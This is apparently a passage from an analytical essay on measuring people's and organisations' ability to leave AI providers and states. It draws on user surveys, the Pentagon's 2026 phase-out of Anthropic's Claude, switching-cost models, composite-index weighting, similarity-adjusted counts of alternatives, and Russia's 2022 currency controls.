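An open protocol makes it easier to connect a second assistant, but it helps someone leave only if the second assistant can do their work. Dependence on a provider is the share of a person's or organisation's work that would stop, or get much worse, without that provider. Market share measures dependence poorly, because a provider can have the same share with a few customers who use nothing else or with many who also use a rival.

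Suppose Norton and Sutton are towns of 100 people, and each person gives AI assistants ten tasks a week. In Norton, 60 people use only provider X and 40 use only provider Y. In Sutton, everyone gives six tasks to X and four to Y. X has 60% of the tasks in both towns. But if X doubled its price, 60 people in Norton would have to start again with an unfamiliar service in order to leave, while everyone in Sutton already uses Y. The 40 people in Norton who use only Y are just as dependent on their provider, although Y has a smaller share of the tasks.

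### Trying a second assistant and relying on it

Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American adults who had used an AI assistant in the past month for *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*. Zou recruited them in June 2026 through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, and weighted their answers to match the age and education of American AI users. A person's main assistant is the one they use for most of their tasks. The last column shows the number of people who use each assistant as their main one, divided by the number who use it at all.

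| Assistant | Used in the past month | Main assistant | Share of its users who rely on it most |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 86% | 58% | 68% |
| Gemini | 77% | 25% | 33% |
| Copilot | 35% | 4% | 12% |
| Claude | 34% | 7% | 21% |

Gemini reaches almost as many people as ChatGPT, but most of its users rely mainly on another assistant. Reliance also varies by task. Claude is the main assistant for only 7% of people, but for 33% of those who use AI for coding. A regulator who looked only at the overall figure would miss a group of programmers who might find Claude hard to replace.

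About four in five people in the survey had tried a second assistant, but only about 43% used different assistants for different kinds of task. Zou calculated the 43% by asking people to name their main assistant for each of six kinds of task, such as coding or personal advice, and counting those who named at least two assistants.

Multi-homing means regularly using more than one provider for the same kind of task. The 43% figure does not quite measure this, so it includes some people who are dependent and leaves out some who are not. Suppose Nadia uses Claude for all her coding and ChatGPT for everything else. She is among the 43%, but if Claude closed she would have no tested replacement for coding. Paul uses ChatGPT for everything and checks every important answer with Gemini. He is not among the 43%, although he could leave ChatGPT tomorrow.

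Zou also asked which assistant people used when their main one was unavailable, and found that they switched mostly for particular tasks. Someone may have an alternative for looking up facts but none for writing code, so a good measure would assess dependence separately for each task.

Using one assistant doesn't prove that someone is stuck with it, either. People who relied mainly on Gemini were the least likely to spread their tasks across assistants (38%, compared with 51% of those who relied mainly on Claude), but they reported the lowest switching costs. Many of them probably resemble Anna, who could leave easily and stays because she is satisfied.

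The survey covers only people who already use AI, and members of an online panel may be more willing than most people to try new software. Zou works for Profound, which helps businesses track how they appear in AI answers and benefits if its clients believe that several assistants matter, although ChatGPT's large lead does little to support that belief.

### Why another survey seems to show easy switching

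Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) concluded more optimistically, in *Beyond Benchmarks*, that switching costs are negligible because a user can simply open another browser tab. In late 2025 they surveyed 388 people, mostly through technology groups on Reddit and professional networks. Of the 170 active users who gave complete answers on this point, 30 (17.6%) had used only one platform in the past six months, and more than half had used three or more.

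Awan and colleagues found that 82% of respondents had actively used two AI platforms in six months, but didn't ask whether they used each for different tasks. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 43% in Zou's survey who use several assistants. It is closer to the four in five in Zou's survey who had tried a second assistant, and those two figures are nearly the same. The samples also differ. Almost 80% of the people in the smaller survey used AI daily and more than a quarter were software developers, so we would expect them to know more alternatives than the average user.

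Neither survey shows that switching is easy. A user can easily open another assistant in a new tab, but it won't have her saved memories and workflows unless she can import them. Some of the people who use several assistants may also still be looking for one they like. Among the 45 Claude users who rated it, those who used more platforms tended to be less satisfied.

The smaller survey also shows signs of habit, which makes leaving harder. People whose first AI tool was ChatGPT rated it 4.2 out of 5 on average, while those who had started with another tool rated it 2.8. Awan and colleagues suggest that people judge later tools by the one they learned first. Another explanation is that many of those who started elsewhere still prefer their first tool and use ChatGPT only occasionally. Either way, someone who tries a rival may give up on it because its answers feel unfamiliar, even if they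 are equally good.

### What users do when a service gets worse

A better test of dependence is how people respond when a provider raises its price or withdraws something they value. Awan and colleagues asked 69 paying ChatGPT users what they would do if the price rose by 25%:

| Response | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the current plan | 30 | 43% |
| Move to a cheaper plan | 15 | 22% |
| Switch to a competitor | 14 | 20% |
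| Stop using AI tools | 10 | 14% |

If everyone did as they said, 35% would leave ChatGPT. Its revenue from this group would fall by about a quarter, even if the people on cheaper plans still paid almost the old price. That would give subscribers a lot of leverage, but the answers are probably exaggerated, because saying in a survey that you would cancel takes no effort, just like saying you want to emigrate. One in seven said they would give up AI altogether over a few dollars a month, which is hard to believe when most people in the survey used it every day.

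The survey also asked people whether they had already changed their main assistant. Of the 14 who had switched to Claude, 11 came from ChatGPT, as did 18 of the 21 who had switched to Gemini. ChatGPT had the most users to lose, so these counts do not show that its users are more likely to leave. The survey asked only about a person's previous main assistant, so it cannot identify people who left ChatGPT, tried something else and came back.

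OpenAI's withdrawal of the ChatGPT model GPT-4o comes closer to a real test. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users who were attached to the older model's warm style complained loudly, and some threatened to cancel. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users. In Hirschman's terms, users had succeeded through voice backed by a threat of exit. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026, after saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

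That percentage makes the affected group look smaller than it was, because it is a share of all ChatGPT users, and by then only paying users could choose GPT-4o. If one user in 20 paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. The figure also covers use before the withdrawal, so it does not show how many people left afterwards or how many of those returned.

To find out, researchers would have to follow the same people before and after such a change. Suppose they follow 1,000 users of a withdrawn model for three months:

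| What they did | People |
|---|---|
| Carried on with the new model | 700 |
| Kept their account but moved most of their tasks to a rival | 150 |
| Cancelled and stayed away | 100 |
| Cancelled and came back | 50 |

The provider would record 150 cancellations, or 15%. But 250 people have moved most or all of their work elsewhere, which is a better measure of what the provider lost. The 50 who came back show that cancelling is easier than staying away. Asking them why they returned would help separate those who found the rivals worse from those who could not rebuild their old setup elsewhere.

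### Dependence in an organisation

People who use an assistant at work often can't decide for themselves whether to leave it. In Zou's survey, 79% of ChatGPT's paying users bought their own plan, but only 28% of Copilot's did. An employer or school provided the other plans. Researchers therefore need to measure the dependence of organisations as well as individuals.

*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) lists what ties an organisation to a model once it is in use: workflows, fine-tuning, prompt collections, and other software built on the model. Four measures would capture most of these ties. The table applies them to an imaginary insurer with ten critical tasks, meaning tasks that would disrupt an essential service if they stopped for a day.

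| Measure | What it counts | The insurer's result |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration | Share of critical tasks on the main provider | 8 of 10 |
| Tested replacements | Other providers that have recently done the task to the required standard | 4 each for five tasks, none for the other five |
| Shared dependence | Tasks whose provider and replacements all need the same cloud or other supplier | 4 of the 5 that have replacements |
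| Time to exit | Time from the decision to leave until the old provider is no longer needed | 24 weeks |

Counting critical tasks works better than counting requests or spending. The insurer might send 95% of its requests to a provider that summarises emails, but depend far more on the one that handles a few hundred urgent claims. Averages can also mislead. Half of the insurer's critical tasks have no tested replacement, even though the average is two per task.

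Replacements also offer less protection if they share a weakness. Suppose two AI providers are each unavailable 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both will be down 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. But if half of each provider's failures come from a cloud they share, both will be down about 0.5% of the time, or nearly two days a year. The insurer would have two contracts, but its backup would fail about half the time it was needed.

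An organisation that keeps its data with one cloud company can often add a second developer's model there quickly, without moving the data. This makes it easier to leave the first developer but harder to leave the cloud company, so researchers should measure dependence on each separately.

The available figures on firms mostly show how many models they use. Awan and colleagues cite a mid-2025 survey of 150 technical leaders by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, in which most organisations used several models at once. The survey is old for such a fast-moving market, and Menlo has invested in Anthropic, which the survey placed ahead of OpenAI among businesses. A firm that uses one model for coding and another for customer service counts as using several, even if neither could replace the other. A national statistics office could learn more by asking firms how many of their critical tasks they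 had run successfully on a second provider in the past six months.

### The Pentagon removes Claude

The US Department of Defense became a test case for most of these measures in 2026, when it ordered its staff and contractors to stop using Anthropic's Claude. In July 2025 it had awarded contracts of $200 million each to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's company xAI. But Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* reports that Claude was still the only leading model on the Pentagon's classified networks in February 2026. Counting contracts would therefore have shown four providers, even though only one was ready for classified work.

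An important reason the Pentagon came to depend on Anthropic was its earlier choice of cloud company. According to a defence official, Anthropic's tools were the easiest to run on Amazon Web Services, the largest part of the Pentagon's cloud. Google ran its models on its own cloud, and OpenAI worked mainly with Microsoft's.

Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon insisted on using it for all lawful purposes. Officials threatened to end the partnership and label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. They also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, which could have stopped Anthropic from leaving by letting the Pentagon use Claude without the company's permission.

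Anthropic did not give in, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk on 3 March. Air Force Times reports that the designation barred the Pentagon and its contractors from using Anthropic's products after a six-month phase-out. The Pentagon's threat to leave was credible, but it failed because Anthropic valued its limits on surveillance and weapons more than the contract. In this respect, Anthropic resembled a government in Clark and colleagues' game that can do without the citizen.

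Estimates of how long the change would take varied widely, partly because people were estimating different things:

| Who | Estimate | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| Hegseth, late February | Immediate | The end of use |
| People familiar with the dispute, February | 3 months or longer | Getting an equally powerful tool onto classified networks |
| The same people | 12 months or longer | Replacing everything Claude did |
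| Pentagon officials, after the dispute escalated | More than a month | Replacing Anthropic's products |
| The March order | 6 months | The phase-out |
| Joe Saunders, head of a defence software company | 12 to 18 months | Certifying a new system in place of an old one |

The Star's *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026) reports Hegseth's remark, and heise online's *Pentagon begins replacing Anthropic, OpenAI AI services ready* reports the officials' estimate of more than a month.

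The Pentagon had chosen to leave Anthropic, but for many of its users the change was closer to being cut off. Many of the people who had to carry out the order did not want to. A contractor quoted in Air Force Times said career IT staff hated the move because they had only just made military users comfortable with AI. The same contractor called Claude the best model and complained that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Some staff delayed the change because they were still using Claude to build automated workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to move slowly, hoping the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Others complied to protect their careers.

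The removal still went faster than the longest estimates. In June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements across its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, told reporters that the move was about 90% complete, and he expected to finish by the end of the month (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). On that schedule, the exit would take about seven months, slightly longer than the order allowed.

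The 90% figure should be treated with some caution because it was a spoken estimate from an official who supported the move, and it is unclear whether it refers to systems, users or tasks. If the Pentagon moved its simplest systems first, the last 10% could be much harder to move. A useful report would give both the time needed to move 90% of critical tasks and the time needed to move all of them.

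Michael also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute with Anthropic, because any provider might fall behind its rivals. This is a stronger argument for tested replacements than the dispute itself, since it also applies to customers on good terms with their provider.

Leaving Anthropic did not necessarily make the Pentagon less dependent on Amazon. According to heise online, the government began using OpenAI's models through Amazon's cloud. A measure that counted only AI developers would record this as a complete exit. It would have to count cloud companies too to show that, for these models at least, the earlier dependence on Amazon remained.

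### Swapping the model and rebuilding the work

Changing which model answers a request can be quick, but most of the Pentagon's work in replacing Claude involved other tasks. Defense One's sources expected staff to reconfigure the data they fed into models, review how they shared data with intelligence agencies that also used Claude, and check that the replacements worked as the military expected.

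The Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir supplies for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting, shows the difference. It used prompts and workflows developers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. According to The Star, Palantir would have to connect another model and rebuild parts of its software, and nobody could say how long that would take. In September Michael said that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". If that means at least two months, Palantir needed little more than four. Even a large system with complicated software can therefore change models in well under a year when the customer insists.

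Other losses would not appear in a count of systems. Developers told Air Force Times that they would lose the agents they had created to search large amounts of data. Some staff went back to using Microsoft Excel to do by hand what Claude had done for them. An office that does this has stopped using Claude without replacing it. Time to exit should therefore run until the organisation can do the work to its old standard or decides it no longer needs the work.

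People disagree about whether the Pentagon has reached that point. Michael said that military users of Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than both. This may well be true, because the rivals' models had improved since March. But one official told Vincent that work which took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with Claude. That comparison is not a fair test of the models, because the official was describing GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work, and blamed its lack of agents and of any way to connect AI to an inbox. Better models alone would not add those functions.

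A worked example shows how little of the time to exit may depend on the model. Suppose that our insurer has to replace the AI that handles urgent claims, and that each step starts when the previous one ends:

| Step | Without a tested replacement | With one |
|---|---|---|
| Agree a contract | 3 weeks | Done |
| Connect the new model | 1 week | Done |
| Rebuild prompts and workflows | 6 weeks | Done |
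| Test and certify the system | 10 weeks | Done |
| Train staff | 4 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Time to exit | 24 weeks | 4 weeks |

Connecting the model takes one of the 24 weeks. If AI coding agents cut the rebuilding from six weeks to one, the insurer would still need 19 weeks, because certification and training would take as long as before. Better AI may therefore shorten exit much less for hospitals, banks and armies than for a small software company that can test a new model in an afternoon.

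To keep a replacement ready, an organisation has to pay for a second contract, repeat its tests whenever either model changes, and give another company access to its data. Suppose this costs the insurer $80,000 a year, and a sudden cut-off would cost it $40,000 a week until the replacement was working. Having the replacement ready would avoid 20 weeks of these losses, or $800,000, so it pays for itself if the chance of a sudden cut-off is above 10% a year. With six months' notice, which is what the Pentagon gave itself, the insurer could switch before losing the old provider, and having a replacement ready would save much less. An organisation therefore needs to know both its time to exit and how much notice it would get.

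Air Force Times reports that officials and contractors had to decide whether to move fully to another provider or remove Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly. Keeping the old workflows would have made sense if a settlement was likely, but it meant maintaining software that nobody was allowed to use. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026), making a quick return less likely.

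### Dependence before anyone leaves

Few customers have the Pentagon's money or authority. Dependence may harm ordinary firms even without a dispute, by giving the provider less reason to fix problems. Burnat and Davidson model how this could happen with one AI provider and one customer. The provider decides how much to spend on making its system less harmful. The customer then decides how closely to monitor the system. Monitoring costs money but can produce evidence of harm.

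Evidence is useful to a customer only if the customer can act on it, for instance by leaving or demanding compensation. In the model, a switching cost of *s* divides the value of acting by 1 + *s*. Evidence is therefore worth half as much when *s* is 1 as when switching is free, and a tenth as much when *s* is 9. A customer with a high switching cost monitors less. The provider expects this and spends less on safety, because it is less likely to face a penalty.

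Burnat and Davidson work through an example in which the probability of harm is 0.6 if the provider does nothing:

| Switching cost *s* | Strong independent audits | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | No | 0.37 |
| 1 | No | 0.27 |
| 1 | Yes | 0 |

Easier switching reduces the harm by about a quarter, and adding strong audits removes the rest. Burnat and Davidson also show that sufficiently strong audits work however high the switching cost is, so a regulator does not have to make exit easy before it can protect customers who cannot realistically leave. The numbers are illustrative, so they do not show how large either effect would be in practice.

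The model probably overstates how powerless a dependent customer is, because switching costs in the model weaken every kind of response equally. In reality, they make it harder to leave but don't necessarily make it harder to claim compensation. A hospital whose contract guarantees payment for serious errors has reason to look for them, even if replacing the provider would take two years. Researchers who find that a customer has no tested replacement should therefore read its contract before concluding that it has no leverage.

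## Can exit be reduced to one number?

The same person may be free to emigrate, able to take most of her savings with her, and unable to do her job without one AI provider. An index would combine measures of all three into a single score. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) describes a long dispute over whether to do this. Supporters believe a single figure can capture something real and attracts the attention of journalists and policymakers. Opponents would publish only the separate indicators, because they consider any choice of weights arbitrary.

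The case for an index of exit depends on three premises: that one number gets more attention than five, that it allows comparison over time, and that a high score on one part can make up for a low score on another. The first is plausible, but the added attention makes a misleading number more harmful. Comparison over time works if researchers keep the method fixed or recalculate earlier years when they change it. The premise that a high score can make up for a low one is much harder to defend.

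### Combining five scores

Suppose a country has these scores, from 0 (closed) to 1 (open): movement 0.9, money 0.8, data 0.9, interoperability 0.8 and alternative AI providers 0.1. The geometric mean in the table is the fifth root of their product.

| Rule | Result | If the provider score fell to 0 | When the rule fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.70 | 0.68 | People need only one of the five, and equal numbers need each |
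| Geometric mean | 0.55 | 0 | Every part matters, and a low score matters more than a high one |
| Minimum | 0.1 | 0 | Leaving requires every part |
| Maximum | 0.9 | 0.9 | Any one open route is enough |

The right rule depends on whether one open route can replace another. Before the Berlin Wall was built, East Germans could leave through Berlin although the main border was closed. One open route was enough, so the maximum is a better guide than the average, which would have rated the country half closed. Someone leaving an AI assistant needs her data, her connections to other tools and a second provider. The minimum fits her case because an excellent data export does not help her if no other provider can do the work.

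The geometric mean is a compromise. If the provider score halved to 0.05, the average would fall only from 0.70 to 0.69, while the geometric mean would fall from 0.55 to 0.48. But the geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, even if that score concerns something few people need.

Existing indices mostly use averages. The *2020 Index of Economic Freedom* (2020) acknowledges that a country can score as high as 67 out of 100 on one of its components, which weights three factors equally, even with a zero on one of those factors.

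Even the minimum of all five scores is misleading, because the scores apply to different kinds of exit. A citizen who wants to emigrate needs movement and money, and the lower of those two scores is 0.8. An AI user who wants to switch needs data, interoperability and another provider, and the lowest of those three scores is 0.1. A national score of 0.1 would wrongly suggest that people cannot leave the country.

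### How weights decide the result

A broad average can give exit little weight. The *Human Freedom Index* (Vásquez, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025), from the Cato Institute and Canada's Fraser Institute, scores 165 countries and territories from 0 to 10 in 12 areas, such as religion, sound money and movement. Each area has the same weight, so movement makes up about 8% of the total.

According to the Cato Institute, Albania's movement score fell by a third between 2019 and 2021, from 9.9 to 6.6. Its overall score fell only from 8.05 to 7.74, and it dropped two places in the ranking. The movement score combines two sources. One fell from 10 to 3.3 and returned to 10 in 2022, which suggests temporary pandemic restrictions, while the other rose slightly. In Algeria, the two sources have differed for years. Their scores for 2023 were 7.4 and 3.3, and the published movement score was 5.4.

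Small changes in the weights can reverse a comparison. Albania scored slightly higher overall in 2021 than in 2005 (7.74 against 7.70), although its movement score was far lower (6.6 against 9.7). Raising the weight of movement from 8% to about 10% would be enough to put 2005 ahead. If movement made up half of the index, 2005 would score 8.6 and 2021 would score 7.2.

A country's rank also depends on how much weight personal and economic freedom each get. The Cato Institute's *2024 Human Freedom Index* places Barbados just above Hong Kong, at 7.75 and 7.73. Barbados does better on personal freedom, which makes up seven of the 12 areas, and Hong Kong does better on economic freedom, which makes up the other five. A forerunner, *An Index of Freedom in the World*, gave the two halves equal weight. With equal weights, Hong Kong would lead by 7.85 to 7.62.

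The Cato Institute argues that economic freedom deserves its large share because economic activity fills much of daily life and people who earn their living independently are harder to coerce. It also publishes the data so that others can choose different weights. This is a reasonable way to build a general index of freedom, but it gives no reason to think that 8% is the right weight for someone who needs to escape.

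An index gives zero weight to anything it leaves out. The V-Dem index of private civil liberties combines freedom of movement with freedom of religion, freedom from forced labour, and property rights (Our World in Data, *Private civil liberties index*, 2026). Neither that index nor the Human Freedom Index has a category for dependence on an AI provider, so both could stay unchanged even if that dependence became severe.

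### When only the rich can leave

An average over people can hide as much as an average over scores. Suppose a country has 25 rich people and 75 others, and a government office lets one applicant in five leave, whatever their income. The government then replaces the office with a passport fee that only the rich can afford. The average chance of being able to leave rises from 20% to 25%, even though 75 people can no longer leave at all.

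| People able to leave | Rich | Others | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under the old system | 5 of 25 (20%) | 15 of 75 (20%) | 20% |
| With the fee | 20 of 25 (80%) | 3 of 75 (4%) | 23% |

The share of people who can leave has risen, but four-fifths of the poorer people who could leave before no longer can. These people may also lose influence at home if the rich leave instead of pressing for reform, just as the demanding parents in Hirschman's example left the declining school. A measure weighted by wealth would show an even larger improvement, because most of the country's money could now go abroad.

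Weighting countries by population corrects a different error. Vásquez and colleagues find that 39.4% of the world's people live in the least free quarter of countries and only 13.8% in the freest quarter, so a plain average over countries overstates the typical person's freedom. But population weights still give everyone in a country the same score. To detect the effect of the passport fee, researchers would have to publish results by income and report the worst-off group separately.

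An experiment on hiring shows how an average can hide people with no options. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) simulated firms that use language models to rank real résumés and interview the top quarter. With 20 firms, applicants averaged five interviews each, whichever models the firms used. But around 20% of applicants got no interviews when each firm used a randomly chosen model, compared with about 0.3% if each firm had ranked applicants at random.

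Random ranking understates how many applicants every firm would reject, since some applicants suit a job badly and any competent firm would turn them down. Still, a researcher could not tell from the average of five interviews whether 0.3% or 20% of applicants had been shut out everywhere.

### When every alternative is the same

Those applicants had 20 employers to try, but similar models made similar decisions about them. Leaving a state or an AI service is also much less useful if every alternative has the same rules or runs on the same model.

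Economists have found freedom of choice hard to measure. Pattanaik and Xu, in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (1990), showed that under three plausible assumptions, the only way to compare sets of options is to count them. Bervoets and Gravel, in *Appraising Diversity with an Ordinal Notion of Similarity* (2006), object that counting treats a choice between a red car and a blue car as offering as much freedom as a choice between a red car and a train. They propose judging a set by its two most different options, but admit that this ignores too much, because it implies that a traveller who can walk or take a train gains no freedom from also having a bicycle and a car.

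Ecologists have a measure that avoids both problems. Leinster and Meckes (2015), in *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond*, describe a family of diversity measures that includes this one:

*D* = 1 / Σ *p*ᵢ*Z*ᵢⱼ*p*ⱼ

Here *p*ᵢ is the weight of option *i*, the weights add up to 1, and *Z*ᵢⱼ is the similarity of options *i* and *j*, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). The sum runs over all pairs and gives the expected similarity of two options picked at random. If *n* options have equal weights and every pair has the same similarity *s*, the formula becomes *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*s*). Ten such options therefore count as one if they are identical and as ten if they have nothing in common.

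The same formula appears in work on groups of AI forecasters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that the errors of agents using the same model had a correlation of 0.68, which makes ten agents equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. A market of ten agents was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single agent, which was right 70.2% of the time. Ten assistants built on one model might likewise give a dissatisfied user little more choice than one.

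To apply this to exit, researchers could list the user's present service and every alternative she could really use, calculate *D*, and subtract 1 for the present service. The result is the effective number of alternatives. Services that are nearly identical should share weight. Leinster and Meckes give the example of a pond with two very similar frog species and one newt species, where weighting the three equally would make the pond two-thirds frog. They prove that some set of weights gives the greatest diversity no matter how much importance one gives to rare species, and those are the weights to use here.

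### Testing the measure on AI services and on states

The first test case is a user of one AI service who could switch to two others. The table shows how many alternatives she effectively has if every pair of services is as similar as pairs of models were in various studies.

| Measure of similarity | Similarity | Effective alternatives, out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of forecasting errors | 0.74–0.82 | 0.1–0.2 |
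| Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 0.60 | 0.4 |
| The same, corrected for chance | 0.40 | 0.7 |
| Shared errors, corrected for chance and for misleading questions | About 0.14 | 1.3 |

The first row uses results for GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compared their forecasts on 568 yes-or-no questions. The row probably exaggerates the models' similarity, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three. If two forecasters guess independently, with forecasts spread around 50% by a standard deviation of 20 points, and half of the events happen, their errors will still have a correlation of about 0.86.

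The next two rows use the 71 models that Kim and colleagues compared on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time, whereas random choice among three wrong answers would give 33%. More accurate models agreed more, even if different companies had built them. The last row uses a typical value from *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026), which tested 38 models and also allowed for questions with a wrong answer that nearly every model is prone to choose.

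The user's number of alternatives therefore ranges from almost none to more than one, depending on how similarity is defined. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) found that much of the apparent similarity between models disappeared when they allowed for the difficulty of each question, and some pairs looked less alike than chance would predict. But OpenAI's models also seemed unrelated when compared only with one another, because the method treated every shared mistake as a sign of a hard question. Their similarity became visible again once the researchers added other companies' models. A test that judges difficulty only from the models in a market could therefore make the market look diverse even if all its models were alike.

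Tieman and Markou offer a partial solution that does not require access to the models' internals. They asked each model 100 open-ended questions and measured how much space a compression program saved by compressing two models' answers together, after adjusting for how often each character appeared. A large saving means the answers share patterns. Pairs with fewer shared patterns also shared fewer errors on ten unrelated tests, and the most different pairs had about half the excess agreement of the most similar ones. The relationship is modest, so a regulator could use this method to choose which models to compare closely, but not as a substitute for that comparison.

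A second test for states can use the personal freedom scores in the 2024 edition of the Cato Institute's Human Freedom Index. Suppose a Russian could move to Belarus, Kazakhstan or Armenia.

| Country | Personal freedom, 2022 |
|---|---|
| Belarus | 4.85 |
| Russia | 4.94 |
| Kazakhstan | 6.01 |
| Armenia | 8.21 |

Leinster and Meckes suggest turning a distance *d* into a similarity of *e*⁻ᵈ. Countries one point apart then have a similarity of 0.37, and countries three points apart 0.05. With the weights that maximize diversity, the three destinations count as 1.3 alternatives. The measure handles near copies well, since removing Belarus, which is almost a copy of Russia, lowers the result by less than 0.05, while removing Armenia lowers it by 0.8.

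It also fails if Syria, which scores 2.25, is added. The result would rise by almost 0.9, more than Armenia contributes, because Syria is very different from the other countries. Researchers should therefore count only places that would be better for the person on the issue that makes her want to leave. That rule would also exclude Belarus because of its freedom score and, for a conscript, for the stronger reason that Belarusian border officers now enforce Russian travel bans.

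The choice of similarity measure for AI models should also depend on why the user is leaving. A user who leaves because of a price rise does not care whether two models make the same mistakes, but a hospital that wants an independent check on a diagnosis does. A separate measure for each common reason for leaving would be more useful than one general measure.

### How companies and governments could cheat

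A company can offer an export button that produces a file no rival can use. A state can keep a law that guarantees free travel and stop its critics at the airport. Measures based on rules or advertised features would give both full marks. Measures based on completed exits are harder to fool:

| What a simple measure counts | How to fake it | A harder test |
|---|---|---|
| Legal right to leave | Keep the law and use secret bans | Share of each group that tries to leave and succeeds |
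| Export button | Send an incomplete or unreadable file | Outsiders move an account and try to work with it |
| Number of AI providers | Sell one model under ten names | Effective number of alternatives |
| Official exchange rate | Refuse to sell dollars at that rate | Street price of a dollar |

All of these tests can be cheated. A company that recognised the testers' accounts could give them better exports than other users get, so testers should move volunteers' ordinary accounts. A government could reduce the number of failed departures by refusing people passports before they try to leave. The street price is harder to manipulate because many buyers and sellers set it.

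The rule for combining scores also affects which scores are worth faking. Suppose the government in the five-score example repeals some currency rules on paper, raising its money score from 0.8 to 1. The average rises from 0.70 to 0.74, though nobody has gained another AI provider. The minimum stays at 0.1, since easy improvements to other scores don't affect it. But using the minimum gives the government a strong reason to fake the provider score. If ten companies reselling one model raised that score to 1, the minimum would rise from 0.1 to 0.8.

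### What can be put into numbers now

Researchers can already quantify many of the rules on travel, money and data. They can also test how much of an exported account works elsewhere and measure how long an organisation takes to replace a provider. These measurements require effort and access, but they don't require new theory.

Some aspects of exit are only partly measurable. Surveys give a rough estimate of the share of people who want to leave but can't. Lawyers and support groups encounter some of the people on secret lists of those barred from leaving. Estimates of how similar AI models are depend heavily on the method used. People who have stopped wanting to leave are even harder to count.

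An index handles such gaps badly. If nobody could measure the provider score in the five-score example, the average of the other four would be 0.85, so the country would look more open because its worst score was missing. A table could leave that row blank, so readers would see that the score is unknown. It could also give separate results for citizens, firms and AI users, and for rich and poor people.

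A table attracts less attention than a ranking, and a government or company can quote whichever row makes it look best. Researchers could limit such selective quoting by choosing the rows in advance and always reporting the lowest score first, along with the group it affects. "People can emigrate, but most hospitals have no second AI provider" is nearly as easy to report as a score of 0.70, and much more informative.

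On this evidence, a table is better than an index for measuring exit as a whole. An index still makes sense for one group and one kind of exit, where researchers can say which parts a person needs. For AI users, the index would be the lowest of the scores for data, interoperability and alternative providers, with all three scores printed beside it.

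## Which measure would move first

Someone deciding whether to renew a passport or pay for a second AI provider needs to know how freely people can leave today and which measure would change first if leaving were becoming harder. A leading indicator is a measure that changes before the event it predicts.

### What makes a warning useful

A good leading indicator of lost exit moves early, is published often, rarely gives false alarms and is hard to falsify. How early it has to move depends on how long leaving takes. If a family needs six weeks to collect its documents, sell its car and book flights, a signal two months before the border closes gives them enough time, but a signal five days before is too late even if it is always right.

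Measures that respond quickly are often noisy. Flight prices change by the minute, but they also rise before every holiday. Expert ratings avoid most of that noise, but they come out once a year, and a cautious threshold can delay the warning further. The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) counts a country as becoming more autocratic only once its electoral democracy score, which runs from 0 to 1, has fallen by more than 0.1. This avoids mistaking noise for decline, but a score that falls by 0.03 a year doesn't pass the threshold until the fourth year. People living in the country get no warning for the first three years, although the method later dates the start of the decline correctly.

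### Russia in 2022

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022 and began restricting the movement of money within a week. Russians could still leave, but many could not take their savings. From 1 March, Vladimir Putin banned residents from transferring foreign currency abroad, according to Fortune's *Bank of Russia reassures servicing of existing debt will continue* (2022). TASS's *Putin bans export of foreign currency cash over $10,000* (2022) reported that from 2 March travellers could take no more than $10,000 in foreign cash out of the country. A week later, the central bank barred banks from selling foreign currency for six months. People who already had foreign currency accounts could withdraw at most $10,000 in that time, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Bans Foreign Currency Sales* (2022).

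Flight prices had moved sooner. An analysis from the economic research network CEPR compared prices for the same flights and found that they rose 140% in the first days of the invasion. Demand probably rose by more than that, because airlines cannot sell more seats on a full flight. But European countries closed their airspace to Russian airlines within days, so part of the price rise reflected a shortage of flights.

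Russia then loosened its limits on transferring money abroad. Bank of Russia's *New caps set on individuals’ money transfers abroad* describes one step, and by July most people could transfer up to $1 million a month. An index of capital controls would therefore have shown exit becoming easier just before the next shock. The limit on cash stayed, and Global Trade Alert's *Russian Federation* still lists no end date for it.

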